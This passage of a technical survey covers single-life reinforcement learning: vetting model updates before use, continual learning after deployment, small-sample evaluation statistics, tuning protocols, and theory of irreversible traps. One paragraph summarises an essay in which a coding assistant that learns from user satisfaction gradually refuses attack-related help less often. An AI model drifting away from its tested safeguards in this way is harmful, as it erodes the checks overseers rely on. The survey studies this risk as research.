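A robot can also react to a change that will soon pass. If a gust of wind triggers fine-tuning, the robot may learn to lean into a wind that has stopped. *$\varepsilon$-WM* (2026) requires that a passing disturbance not degrade an adaptive world model's good predictions. On four datasets, $\varepsilon$-WM's prediction error was at least 6.6% lower than that of the best of ten other models, both with and without recent changes. More accurate predictions should help a robot decide when to learn, but this comparison doesn't measure whether the robot would complete its task.

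### Testing an update before using it

Once a robot acts on an update, the update influences what the robot observes next, so later observations no longer independently test whether the update was good. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing each update on a copy of the model while the old version stays in control.

VANE changes only a bank of eight *latent prompts*, arrays of numbers that a VLA policy receives along with the image and instruction. The rest of the policy stays frozen. Its learning signal comes from predicting a compressed version of the camera image eight steps ahead, so the robot only has to wait to find out whether a prediction was right. An update goes through four steps:

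1. VANE monitors the policy's attention, the weight it gives to different parts of its input. A sudden shift, such as one when the gripper touches an object, triggers a proposal.
2. VANE copies the prompts and takes one gradient step on the copy, concentrating on the parts of the image with the most attention.
3. The old prompts keep controlling the robot. Meanwhile, VANE compares how well the old and new prompts predict the next four available future images.
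4. VANE adopts the new prompts if they pass the test, and otherwise discards them.

The test uses the relative improvement in prediction loss,

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{old}}}.$$

To pass, the new prompts must have $R > 0$ for the selected parts of the image, have $R \ge 0$ for the whole image, and improve the selected parts in at least three of the four comparisons. Only 19.4% of proposals passed.

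Ji and colleagues measured the effect of the test on four simulated tasks with a WidowX arm, using a simpler version with a single prompt.

| How the prompt changes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No updates | 67.5% |
| Update at every opportunity | 67.5% |
| Update at attention shifts, without a test | 67.3% |
| Update at attention shifts, after passing the test | 69.0% |

Untested updates brought no benefit, whether frequent or rare, so the gain seems to come from testing them. The gain is small, especially with the full bank of prompts, where success rose from 70.7% to 71.2%. Most of the 3.2-percentage-point improvement reported in the abstract comes from replacing the single prompt with the bank. On a second simulated robot, tested updates improved three of four versions by 0.3 to 1.1 points and made the fourth worse by 0.6.

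The test measures how well the prompts predict images, not how well the robot does its task. A robot stuck behind a slab could adopt an update because the update better predicts that the view will stay the same. The new prompts also never control the robot during the test, so passing the test provides no direct evidence about the actions they will produce. All of VANE's results come from simulation.

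### An update is itself an action

Without resets, a bad update can ruin the attempt, just as driving off a ledge can. Reloading the old weights restores the old policy, but it doesn't bring back an object that the robot dropped down a shaft after the update.

| Method | What an update can change | What limits the damage | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT-VLA, from Liu and colleagues | A small set of added weights | Small updates; the original weights return at the start of each run | A single life has only one run, so a bad update can last until the end |
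| Reward-free adaptation, from Orsula and colleagues | The dynamics model and the whole policy | A frozen reward predictor; a learning rate ten times lower for the world model | Nothing checks the new policy before the robot uses it |
| Error-triggered fine-tuning, from Domberg and Schildbach | The whole world model and policy | Learning starts only after a detected change and stops when the measures settle | The robot acts on every update while it is still learning |
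| VANE, from Ji and colleagues | Latent prompts only | A test on later observations | The test covers predictions, not actions |

VANE's safeguard is the most relevant to a single life, because it acts before the robot uses the update. But no method in the table checks what the updated policy would do near a hazard. Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that a reinforcement learning agent has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. An agent can't learn this way if its first fall ends the attempt, and they add that such exploration is usually unacceptable on real machines.

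The acceptable risk depends on what happens if the robot stops learning. Domberg and Schildbach compare an inspection robot in a factory with a rover on another planet. If the inspection robot damages a joint, it only has to adapt enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic. No mechanic can reach a stuck rover, so it may have to keep adapting despite further wear. A bad update could do more harm to a rover that still moves, even slowly, than to one that is stuck.

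Engineers can also borrow safeguards from larger deployments. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends testing each proposed update on a fixed set of scenarios, introducing it gradually and keeping an earlier version as a backup. If warning signs build up, the system should stop learning, restore the earlier version, restrict its actions or ask for human review.

A single-life robot can store test scenarios and an old copy of its weights, but it can't try an update on other robots first or call a person. The stored scenarios can mislead it if they come from the source environment. On the point mass, for example, steering hard downwards would look like a mistake in any scenario without wind, even though it is the right action during the attempt. Scenarios about hazards that haven't changed, such as stopping before a ledge, should be more reliable.

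### Should deployed systems keep learning?

In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether AI systems should keep learning after deployment. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning systems should keep learning as long as they still receive a reliable reward. Machines wear out, goals change, and an agent's own actions alter its surroundings, so no finite training phase can prepare it for everything. A fixed policy therefore gets worse until people retrain it.

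One commercial example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which let its system for matching drivers to riders learn from its own results. This brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year. Another is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and gets new versions several times a day. Programmers became 28% more likely to accept its suggestions, while it made 21% fewer of them.

One objection is that engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before they release it. Behdin and colleagues reply that conditions will drift from those in the test, so a fixed policy can become unsafe too. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that can take over if the learner behaves unexpectedly.

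Critics worry that learning during deployment makes safety tests out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to help with attacks on software. Some users object that they are security professionals, many of them truthfully. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has tried to corrupt it. The essay suggests limiting how far a system may drift from the tested version, logging every update, and separating the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safety. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that malicious users could cause such drift deliberately by feeding the system harmful data.

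Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, recommend testing how a system changes as well as how it starts, but warn that small differences in experience could lead to very different behaviour. A system might also settle into habits that never appeared in testing, so these tests may not be enough. They suggest designs that restrict when learning can happen and can pause it or roll it back. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the risk is much greater if updates are unbounded and unreadable than if they are limited and stored as text. VANE's updates are limited to a small part of the model, but nobody can read them.

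The argument for continued learning gives only limited support to single-life updates. Behdin and colleagues limit it to systems with a trusted reward, while TT-VLA, VANE and the space robots learn from substitutes for one. Lyft and Cursor also learn from millions of decisions, most of which do little harm if they are wrong. A robot under rubble has far fewer decisions to learn from, and a single one may determine whether the attempt succeeds.

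Keeping the policy fixed is also risky when the environment has changed a lot. In Chen and colleagues' tests, fixed policies did much worse than fine-tuned ones, and the unadapted space robots failed at every task. With OpenVLA, which still worked some of the time, updates added only a few percentage points. The case for updating is therefore strongest when the robot is already failing and a bad update can't make it do much worse.

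The critics' worry about slow drift over months matters less in an attempt that lasts minutes or hours, because engineers can discard the changed weights afterwards. Their point about tests still applies, because tests run before the attempt cover only the policy the robot started with.

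## What repeated experiments can say about a single attempt

A single-life agent gets one attempt, but researchers can't tell from one attempt whether a method is good or just got lucky, so they run many and average the results. Chen and colleagues ran ten for each method and task. The average measures how well a method works overall, but someone sending a robot into the rubble needs to know how that one robot might do.

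In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare an algorithm to a subspecies of rat, and each agent it produces to one rat in a maze. Just as rats of the same subspecies differ in their genes and upbringing, agents differ in their networks' random starting weights and in their experiences. A confidence interval for the mean measures how precisely researchers know the agents' average performance. It narrows as they test more agents, but the agents still vary as much as before. Patterson and colleagues therefore also suggest plotting individual runs and reporting a *tolerance interval*, a range meant to contain a chosen share of the agents, such as 90%.

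### When no attempt resembles the average

On the point-mass task, GAIL with a state-only discriminator took 100,900 steps on average, with a median of 101,900, but no agent took close to that many. Five of the ten agents finished within about 3,800 steps, and the other five had not finished at the 200,000-step limit. The median of ten results is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, so it falls between the two groups. An operator who relied on these averages might give a robot enough battery for 110,000 steps, but the robot would still have about an even chance of failing, the same as with enough battery for 4,000 steps.

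Eight successes from ten agents with one life each could mean that every agent has an 80% chance of success, or that eight agents would always succeed and two never would. Ten single attempts can't distinguish these possibilities. In the second case, an operator might identify a bad agent by running it many times in a simulator before deploying it.

### Failures recorded as 200,000 steps

Chen and colleagues record a failed attempt as 200,000 steps, the limit they set. Statisticians call such a result *censored*, because the number of steps needed to finish is known only to exceed the limit, and it may be infinite. The mean therefore depends on the limit.

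Suppose method A finishes in 2,000 steps in eight attempts out of ten and gets permanently stuck in the other two. Method B always takes 50,000 steps.

| Limit | A: mean steps | A: successes | B: mean steps | B: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 9,600 | 8 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 200,000 | 41,600 | 8 | 50,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 201,600 | 8 | 50,000 | 10 |

A has the lower mean for any limit below 242,000 steps, and B has the lower mean above it, although neither method has changed.

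The kitchen averages also depend on the step limit. Fine-tuning averaged 112,500 steps and QWALE 79,900, but their successful attempts took similar times, roughly 54,000 and 50,000 steps. Nearly all of the gap arises because fine-tuning failed two more times than QWALE. If the limit had been a million steps and none of the failed agents had recovered, the means would have been 432,500 and 239,900, and the gap would have grown from about 33,000 steps to 193,000.

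The limit also distorts the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in a mean. For cheetahs that learned from scratch, the published result is 200,000 steps with a standard error of zero, but only because all ten reached the limit without completing the task.

A capped mean makes sense if the limit is real, such as battery life. Otherwise, a curve showing what share of agents had finished by each step would be more useful. Readers could then look up the success rate for any limit up to the one tested.

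### What ten attempts can establish

Chen and colleagues publish success counts without confidence intervals or significance tests. The intervals and p-values below are new calculations from those counts.

A 95% *Wilson interval* gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the observed number of successes. For eight successes in ten attempts, it runs from about 49% to 94%. Even QWALE's ten successes in ten attempts on the cheetah task are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

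*Fisher's exact test* compares two methods using a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if both methods had the same true success rate. The table gives successes out of ten, and each p-value is for the comparison between QWALE and the method to its left.

| Task | QWALE | Fine-tuning | p | GAIL, states only | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
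| Mug | 9 | 7 | 0.58 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Point mass | 8 | 1 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.35 |
| Cheetah | 10 | 5 | 0.03 | 7 | 0.21 |
| Kitchen | 8 | 6 | 0.63 | 6 | 0.63 |

On the point mass task, QWALE is clearly better than fine-tuning. The cheetah result is weaker evidence, because four tasks give four chances to get a low p-value by luck. The kitchen counts show neither that one method is better nor that they are equally good. If the true success rates were 80% and 60%, researchers would need about 90 attempts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with this test.

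QWALE had more successes than state-only GAIL on all four tasks. The results on any one task are not enough to tell the methods apart, but a test that compares them within each task and then combines the results gives p ≈ 0.03. The evidence for QWALE's weighting therefore comes from its consistent advantage across tasks.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows how misleading small samples can be. The 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two runs and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to agree. On the hardest tasks, it still extended about 30% of the mean to either side with 20 runs because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

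*Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) recommends at least 100 runs per algorithm and environment. The recommendation concerns *bootstrap* intervals, which researchers compute by repeatedly resampling their runs. If ten out of ten runs succeed, every resample also contains ten successes, so the bootstrap interval for the success rate would run from 100% to 100%.

A hundred runs are practical in a simple simulation but seldom on a real robot. The Go1 tests of ROAM had three trials per method and task, and even three successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 44%. Patterson and colleagues distinguish scientific studies from demonstrations, which show what a system can do, and three trials are closer to a demonstration.

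### Settings chosen with extra lives

None of these calculations accounts for tuning. Suppose researchers try five learning rates, each with a true success rate of 60%, and run ten attempts with each. The best of the five will average 7.7 successes, so reporting only that one would inflate the success rate to about 77%.

Rerunning the chosen setting with new random seeds removes this luck. But if some learning rates really are better in the target environment, the researchers have still used dozens of lives there to find out which.

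Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the same kind of tuning in research on agents that keep learning. The group later called it *lifetime tuning*, because researchers test each setting over an agent's whole lifetime. Under their alternative, the k-percent protocol, an experiment of $n$ steps goes as follows:

1. Run each candidate setting for only the first $kn/100$ steps.
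2. Choose the best setting from those short runs.
3. Fix it, and run new agents with it for all $n$ steps.

They tested DQN, a deep-learning algorithm that estimates a Q-value for each of a small number of actions, on two tasks lasting 10 million steps each. One was a game of catching falling objects, in which two entries of the agent's observation swapped places every 10,000 steps. The other was balancing a pole on a cart. With $k = 1$, performance collapsed on both tasks after the 100,000-step tuning period, whether they chose the settings by total reward, final performance or the worst run.

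SAC had a similar problem on a simulated four-legged robot that had to switch from walking to running halfway through a million steps. Settings chosen using a short period of walking beat the published defaults at first, but performance then fell and the robot learned almost nothing about running.

Short tuning seems to favour settings that learn quickly at the expense of later learning. In the catching game, the selected learning rate was 0.001 with $k = 1$ and 0.0001 when tuning covered the whole lifetime. Techniques for preserving a network's plasticity often reduced the damage, but none worked everywhere. Layer normalisation did consistently well at pole balancing but failed in the catching game under two of the three ways of choosing settings.

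The group published a later version as *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (2025). All the algorithms succeeded equally with lifetime tuning, but those designed for continual learning did better than standard ones when tuning was limited to part of the lifetime. Lifetime tuning can therefore hide the differences that an experiment is supposed to measure.

These findings apply only partly to a single life. An agent that learns fast and collapses much later may do well if it finishes its one task before the collapse. The protocol also allows too much tuning for single-life learning, because every candidate hyperparameter setting gets a fresh start in the target environment. One percent of a 200,000-step attempt is 2,000 steps, and QWALE's median completion time on the point mass was 1,700 steps, so a researcher could watch whole successful attempts while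 tuning. For a single-life agent, $k$ should be zero in the target environment, and all tuning should happen in the source environment or in rehearsals of other changes.

In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) tested a similar separation for image classifiers that learn new categories over time. They chose settings on one dataset and evaluated them on another with the same number of tasks and categories. In more than 8,000 experiments, most leading algorithms failed to match their reported performance.

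Settings can also fail to transfer between closely related control tasks. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), settings tuned for perpendicular parking also worked for diagonal parking but not for parallel parking, which required different learning rates, more stored experience and longer training. A single-life agent has only one attempt at its task, so it can't test different settings over repeated attempts.

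Later papers have extended the critique. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, point out that tuning in a simulator lets researchers try each setting after a reset and discard the bad trials along with their consequences. They accept this when the aim is to solve the simulator itself, such as finding the best move in a game, but object when the simulator stands in for the real world. Behdin and colleagues want researchers to count tuning as part of deployment.

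One counterargument is that researchers should use whatever gives results fastest and close the gap to deployment later. Vandergrift and colleagues reply that papers should still state how they used the simulator, so that others know what remains to be solved. Cha and Cho's results, from outside reinforcement learning, support the critique, but the reinforcement learning papers behind it come from overlapping groups in Alberta, so they are not fully independent.

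### What a convincing test would report

Before a convincing single-life test, researchers would fix their settings and publish them, along with the number of attempts they made while choosing them. Default settings, like those Chen and colleagues used for SAC, come fairly close to meeting this standard.

The test should also include kinds of change that the developers have not seen, preferably chosen by somebody else. Ten attempts in the same wind show how much luck matters in that wind, but little about how the method would perform with a locked wheel. Chen and colleagues' 40 attempts per method cover only four kinds of change. Trying 40 different changes once each would give a better estimate of how a method would handle the next unfamiliar change, although it would reveal less about each one.

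Researchers should record every human touch on a real robot, including one that only turns it upright. Vandergrift and colleagues allow a robot to ask a person to move it if the request counts as an action within the task. Single-life rules are stricter, so an attempt should count as a failure from the first touch. Researchers can continue the attempt to learn more, but should report the result separately. A combined count of "falls or readjustments", like the one in the Go1 trials, is not enough because it doesn't separate the two.

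Someone who can deploy only once also needs more than an average. With ten attempts, researchers can list all ten results. Under the same conditions, the next attempt has at most a one-in-eleven chance of being worse than all of them. Researchers can also consider the worst run when choosing settings. Mesbahi and colleagues found that this tended to select smaller learning rates and more exploration. In the catching game, it worked better than their other two criteria but didn't prevent the collapse.

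Finally, the report should separate agents that ran out of time from agents that could no longer succeed. Bai and colleagues define terminal failure and reaching the interaction limit as different ways for a trial to end. In a simulator, researchers could let a skilled policy take over where a failed agent stopped. If that policy completes the task, the agent was not trapped, but if it also fails, the agent may or may not have been trapped.

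Behdin and colleagues warn that average reward can hide real differences between agents when some failures are irreversible, because the long-run average then depends on which part of the environment an agent ends up in.

Rare traps are easy to miss. If 5% of attempts end in a trap, there is a 60% chance that none of ten attempts will. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts end in a trap, researchers would need 299 attempts in a row without one.

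## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Chen and colleagues assume that a single-life agent can recover from every mistake. If it can't, even a tiny risk per step matters, because a long attempt has many steps. Suppose an agent enters a trap with probability $p$ at each step, independently of the steps before. It gets through $T$ steps without a trap with probability

$$(1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}.$$

The table shows what this means for a risk of one in 100,000 per step.

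| Length of attempt | Chance of avoiding traps |
|---|---|
| 1,700 steps (QWALE's median on the point mass) | 98% |
| 68,900 steps (QWALE's median on the cheetah) | 50% |
| 200,000 steps (the limit Chen and colleagues set) | 14% |

All ten QWALE cheetahs reached the finish, but the simulator let them get up after every fall. If each step had carried a one in 100,000 risk of leaving a cheetah permanently on its back, a cheetah taking the median time would have had only an even chance of finishing. The risk per step would have to be about one in 20 million for a cheetah to have a 99% chance of avoiding such a fall for all 200,000 steps.

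Real hazards vary from place to place. A rover is in much more danger beside a cliff than on an open plain. When the risk varies, the sum of the risks at each step replaces $pT$. The agent can lower this sum by finishing sooner or by taking safer steps, but sometimes it can't do both.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a conflict. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually. Because a destroyed robot can make no more deliveries, the safe route has the higher expected total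 over 23 or more trips.

A single-life robot makes only one delivery, so the direct route may be the right choice. But under the single-life objective, risks far greater than 1% can be worth taking. With a reward of 1 on success and $\gamma = 0.99$, saving ten steps is worth any chance of destruction below $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. Few people would take that risk with a rescue robot to save ten time steps. Discounting encourages the agent to hurry, and when some mistakes are final, it also encourages the agent to risk making them to save time.

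### Which environments contain traps

Theorists classify environments by which states an agent can reach from which others. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, list these classes, among others:

- **Ergodic.** The agent can get from any state to any other, and will do so whatever policy it follows. A toy boat with a weak motor on a windy pond eventually drifts everywhere.
- **Communicating.** For any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. A rover on flat ground can drive between any two places, but it can also park and stay where it is.
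- **Weakly communicating.** There may also be states that the agent leaves for good whatever it does. A rover that lands on a loose slope slides down to the valley floor, where it can drive anywhere.

Many papers, including that of Sharma and colleagues, use "ergodic" loosely for communicating environments.

A rover on a ridge between two valleys may not belong to any of these classes. If the crater it is looking for is in the left valley and it can't climb back up to the ridge, it can never reach the crater once it enters the right valley.

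For a single-life agent, only the way to success has to stay open. Bartlett and Tewari define a quantity that fits this requirement, the *one-way diameter*:

$$D_{\text{ow}} = \max_s \min_\pi T^\pi_{s \to \bar{s}}.$$

Here $T^\pi_{s \to \bar{s}}$ is the expected number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes from state $s$ to the best state $\bar{s}$. The one-way diameter is the expected length of the quickest route to $\bar{s}$ from the worst starting state. One of their examples has two states. In the first, one action does nothing, and the other moves the agent to the second state with probability $\epsilon$. The agent can never return, so the ordinary diameter, which covers trips between all pairs of states, is infinite. The one-way diameter is only $1/\epsilon$, or 100 steps if $\epsilon = 0.01$. If the second state is success, this is a small single-life task with an irreversible step but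 no trap.

### Dead ends that still look playable

An irreversible mistake can be hard to notice. When a rover falls off a cliff and stops moving, its operators know that the attempt is over. But a rescue robot may cross a slab that then collapses, cutting off the only route to the object. Its motors and cameras still work, so it can keep exploring until its battery runs out.

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) formally defines this second kind of trap. A *dead end* is a state in which the bad outcome hasn't happened yet but is certain to, whatever the agent does. In a *rescue state*, the agent can still guarantee a good outcome by continuing to choose correctly. In the paper's toy example, an agent that enters the dead-end region of a grid may wander for a random number of steps before it reaches a "death gate".

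Their method learns two value functions from recorded data, without discounting. The first uses a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. Its optimal Q-value, $Q_D^*(s,a)$, has a direct meaning, because $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the lowest probability of death that the agent can still achieve after action $a$. A state is a dead end exactly when this probability is 1 for every action. The second value function uses a reward of +1 for recovery and serves as a check on the first. The researchers then limit how often a policy may choose each action:

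$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a).$$

If a treatment leads to death at least 80% of the time even with the best care afterwards, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

They applied the method to hospital records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. Every four hours, doctors had chosen one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs. In the test set, 32.6% of patients who died kept a "red flag" for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. For the patients who died, the method also flagged more than 12% of the treatments they received 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.

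The flags clearly predict death, but they don't prove that a patient was beyond help, because nobody can go back and try a different treatment. A red flag also required an estimated minimum risk of death of only 25%, whereas death is certain at a true dead end. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating a flag as a mathematical dead end. A follow-up, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), adds an estimate of risk to the values and uses records of 6,188 patients from a newer database.

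An engineer could train such a value function before a single-life attempt, but only if the prior data include failures. The hospital data contained almost 2,000 deaths, but a robot whose records come from a building without traps has no examples of getting trapped to learn from.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors and can't go back. In world A, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the right door to a reward of 0 forever. In world B, the rewards are swapped. The agent can't find out which world it is in before it chooses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) takes this example from a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter.

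The table gives the regret after $m$ steps, measured against the best policy for that world.

| Policy | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0 | $m$ |
| Go right | $m$ | 0 |
| Go left with probability $q$ | $(1-q)m$ | $qm$ |

In the last row, the larger of the two regrets is at least $m/2$ for any $q$. Every policy therefore has *linear* regret in at least one world, meaning that the loss grows in proportion to time. Theorists normally call a problem learnable if some algorithm guarantees regret that grows more slowly than time, so the loss per step shrinks to zero. Here the agent learns which world it is in after one step, but by then it can no longer use the information.

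A better learning algorithm or a faster computer can't change this, because the agent needs information about the doors before it chooses. If it has good grounds to be 99% sure it is in world A, it goes left and its expected regret is $0.01m$. This is still linear in $m$ but a hundred times smaller than the regret of choosing wrongly.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The paper sorts the ways around it into three groups: assuming that all errors are recoverable, giving the agent prior knowledge, and letting the agent ask for help. Single-life learning doesn't allow help, so if some errors may be unrecoverable, the agent has to rely on prior knowledge.

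Prior data can help an agent avoid a trap only if they contain information about it. If the left door was safe in the source environment, the data are equally consistent with a target environment where it is still safe and one where the floor behind it has collapsed. So when traps are possible, no method can guarantee success for every pair of source and target environments that the definition of single-life learning allows. Engineers have to add an assumption, such as that a sagging floor is dangerous in any building.

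### When mistakes only cost time

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, state a condition that makes learning possible again. Let the worst possible policy control the agent for $t-1$ steps and then hand over to the optimal policy. Compare the agent's prospects at that point with those it would have had under the optimal policy from the beginning. The environment is *recoverable* if the difference vanishes as $t$ grows:

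$$\sup_\pi \left| \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[V^*(h_{<t})] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V^*(h_{<t})] \right| \to 0.$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, and $V^*$ is the best value the agent can still achieve, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the two-door example, the difference stays at 1 forever.

Leike and colleagues prove that in a recoverable environment, with suitable discounting, an agent that acts optimally in the long run has regret that grows more slowly than time. One such agent uses *Thompson sampling*. It assigns a probability to each environment it might be in, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were in that environment. Then it updates the probabilities based on what it has observed and draws again.

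The condition is stricter than it looks because it depends on how rewards are discounted. A rover on flat ground might wander 100 steps away from the only place where it earns a reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it loses 63% of its remaining value by having to drive back, however late in its life this happens, so flat ground isn't recoverable in this sense. Leike and colleagues suggest weighting rewards by $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ instead, which makes the agent look further ahead as it gets older. With this weighting, the rover loses about 39% of its remaining value if it makes the same detour at step 10,000, and 5% at step 1,000,000.

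### Why an agent may have to try everything

If some mistakes are final, a theorist could hold the agent to a weaker standard called *asymptotic optimality*, which requires only that it eventually act as well as possible from wherever it is. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that meeting even this standard ruins an agent in a dangerous environment.

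In its strong form, asymptotic optimality requires that

$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. In the weak form, only the average difference over time has to vanish. Both values start from the same history, so an agent at the bottom of a pit competes only with the best policy for an agent at the bottom of that pit. If nothing it does there makes any difference, it counts as optimal.

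The standard thus gives the agent no reason to avoid pits. It also forces the agent to try everything. The argument for this starts with a rover that keeps coming back to the edge of a cliff. The rover has driven over the edge $n$ times, where $n$ may be zero, and never does so again.

1. There is another computable world that behaves exactly like the real one until the rover goes over the edge once more. After that, it gives the maximum reward forever.
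2. The rover never goes over the edge again, so its experience would be the same in both worlds.
3. In the second world, going over the edge has a value of 1. The rover's actual value keeps falling short of that by some fixed amount, because Cohen and colleagues assume that rewards in the real world don't approach the maximum forever.
4. The difference therefore doesn't vanish in the second world, and the rover isn't asymptotically optimal.

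To meet the standard, the rover must keep going over the edge for as long as it has the opportunity. It must also keep trying every other computable plan, of any length, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If each fall has at least a 1% chance of destroying the rover, its chance of surviving 459 falls is below 1%, and its chance of surviving an endless series of falls is zero.

According to the theorem, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. So the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second case incapacitation. A rover with a broken axle, for example, can no longer reach the cliff. A similar result holds for the weak form of the standard and covers Thompson sampling.

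### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns agents that run forever and sets no deadline, so it doesn't show that a single attempt will fail. A rover could meet the standard and finish its task after 5,000 steps without going near the cliff.

It also applies only to agents that must do well in *every* computable world, including one where driving off a cliff for the tenth time brings a large reward. An agent that maximises expected reward under its prior beliefs can treat such worlds as too unlikely to justify the risk. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The first action always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the change never happening.

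At the first step, trying the second action is worthwhile because its expected value is at least 0.59, compared with 0.50 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, one more try has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent should stop. It will then miss a change at step 1,000,000, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. Stopping is still sensible where exploring can be fatal, as it would be for a child who jumps from a great height to see if he can fly.

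The outcome then depends on how good the agent's prior beliefs are. Leike proves that a bad prior can make such an agent keep following almost any policy, however poor, as long as that policy keeps earning some reward. An agent that mistakes a cliff for a gentle slope can drive over it even when it isn't exploring.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent with a more modest aim than optimality in every world. It only has to do at least as well as a mentor in the long run, and it leaves exploration to the mentor.

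### A guarantee for one attempt

Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023) claim in *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* that their method "provably enables single-shot learning", meaning learning in a single deployment. They compare this setting to the single-life problem.

The method, MaxDiff, changes what the agent randomises. SAC randomises actions, but random actions don't always lead to varied states. In one test, a point on a plane could move easily up and down but hardly at all from side to side. SAC and a planning method called NN-MPPI explored almost no sideways positions and failed to reach the goal, while MaxDiff succeeded. MaxDiff rewards variety in the states themselves by maximising

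$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \frac{\alpha}{2} \log \det C(s_t)\right].$$

The matrix $C(s)$ measures how widely the agent's states spread over a short interval after $s$. Its determinant is large if they spread in every direction and close to zero if they hardly spread in some direction. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of this bonus.

Ideally, the agent then spreads through its environment in a way that is ergodic in a statistical sense. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) explains that averages along one long trajectory of such a process converge to averages over its long-run distribution of states. One agent that runs for long enough therefore gathers the same kind of experience as many agents with separate starts.

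The guarantee builds on this property. It supposes that some algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy for the MaxDiff objective with high probability, from a reasonable number of samples. Any single run of that algorithm will then, in the long run, come as close to the optimum as a whole collection of runs. This is much less than a promise of success in one attempt:

- Berrueta and colleagues don't prove that their own implementation, which uses neural networks, is such an algorithm.
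- The result holds only in the limit, with no bound on the number of steps.
- "Optimal" refers to the task reward and the bonus together.

Berrueta and colleagues tested MaxDiff without resets on two simulated bodies, with ten runs each. The first was a three-segment swimmer that had to swim as fast as possible in open water, where it could not get stuck. MaxDiff did about as well as with resets, and the ten runs were very similar. The second was an ant-like robot that can flip onto its back and stay there. MaxDiff still did better than SAC and NN-MPPI, but its results varied much more from run to run. The researchers had expected this variation, because a robot that can't get up breaks the ergodicity on which the guarantee depends. They deliberately left out safety measures that might have prevented the flips.

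Even the swimmer experiment differs from a single-life attempt, because the agents learned without prior data and their task could never be completed. The weight $\alpha$ also needs tuning. The researchers ran ten trials per value and found that swimmers improved as $\alpha$ rose to 100 and got worse beyond that.

The bonus could make traps more dangerous, because an agent that spreads out everywhere will also visit the edge of the cliff. It could also make them less dangerous. An upside-down robot can hardly change its state, so its bonus is low, which would steer a planner away from flips it can predict. But the planner would need experience of flipping to predict it, and the bonus would do little to keep the robot out of a pit large enough to drive around in.

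Ergodicity alone doesn't make an agent safe. If every delivery robot eventually breaks beyond repair, the long-run average reward for one robot equals the average over many, because both are zero. Baumann and colleagues mention a more useful condition, that every state is *escapable*, meaning the agent can leave it and reach the states where the best policy operates. Single-life learning started with a similar assumption.

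### What a single-life agent can use

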